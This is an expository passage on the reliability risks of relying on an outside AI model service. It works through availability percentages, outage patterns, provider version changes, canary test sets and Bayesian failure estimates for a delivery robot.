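An operator who relies on an outside model also needs it to be available. Providers often describe availability as a percentage of time, but this doesn't determine the chance of an uninterrupted hour. In a 30-day month, 99.9% availability allows 43 minutes of downtime. If the service has one 43-minute outage a month, starting at a random time, an hour that begins with the service working has a 99.86% chance of passing without an outage. With 43 one-minute outages, the chance is 94%. The operator therefore needs the start and end time of each outage.

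The percentage may still be more useful to someone whose software can wait and retry, since a report that arrives a minute late may not be a failure, though an interrupted phone call probably is. An outage that stops every user at once counts as one event, as with Baidu's robotaxis.

A provider can also change the model while the service stays available. Xingyu Zhao cites a study that found substantial differences between versions of ChatGPT tested only months apart. The provider may also change the prompts, filters, search tools and rules for routing requests, which are all part of the assessed system. Pan and colleagues recommend retesting whatever such a change affects, because the earlier evidence may no longer be valid, but an operator can do this only if they know about the change.

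The Bureau of Indian Standards' outline for the proposed ISO/IEC specification describes a company that buys forecasts from an outside model. New versions make better forecasts, but some return them in a format that the company's software can't read, so the company's system fails after a change the provider may regard as an improvement. The outline suggests estimating how often such changes happen from past ones. If there were four in the last year and the rate is constant, the chance of another is 1.1% in the next day and 0.05% in the next hour.

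The operator can reduce this risk by paying for a fixed version, where the provider offers one, or by regularly running a fixed set of test tasks on the service. Suppose the set has 100 tasks, the model normally fails 1% of them, and the operator raises an alarm after five or more failures. If the failure rate rises to 10%, one round of tests has a 98% chance of raising the alarm. If the rate stays at 1%, the chance of a false alarm is about 0.3%. The same test would almost always miss a rise from 0.1% to 1%, which is also a tenfold increase.

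The robot may also depend on such a service. Suppose it sends four delivery instructions an hour, such as "leave it with the neighbour", to an outside language model. Its 1,000 clean hours then include 4,000 requests that led to no failure, and a flat prior gives a probability of 4,001/4,005, or 0.9990, that the next four will lead to none either. If the provider makes four disruptive changes a year and half of them would cause a failed delivery within the hour, that probability falls to 0.9988. At that rate, there is a 63% chance that the 1,000-hour log contains no disruptive change. If the provider replaced the model this morning, the 4,000 requests are evidence about the old model.
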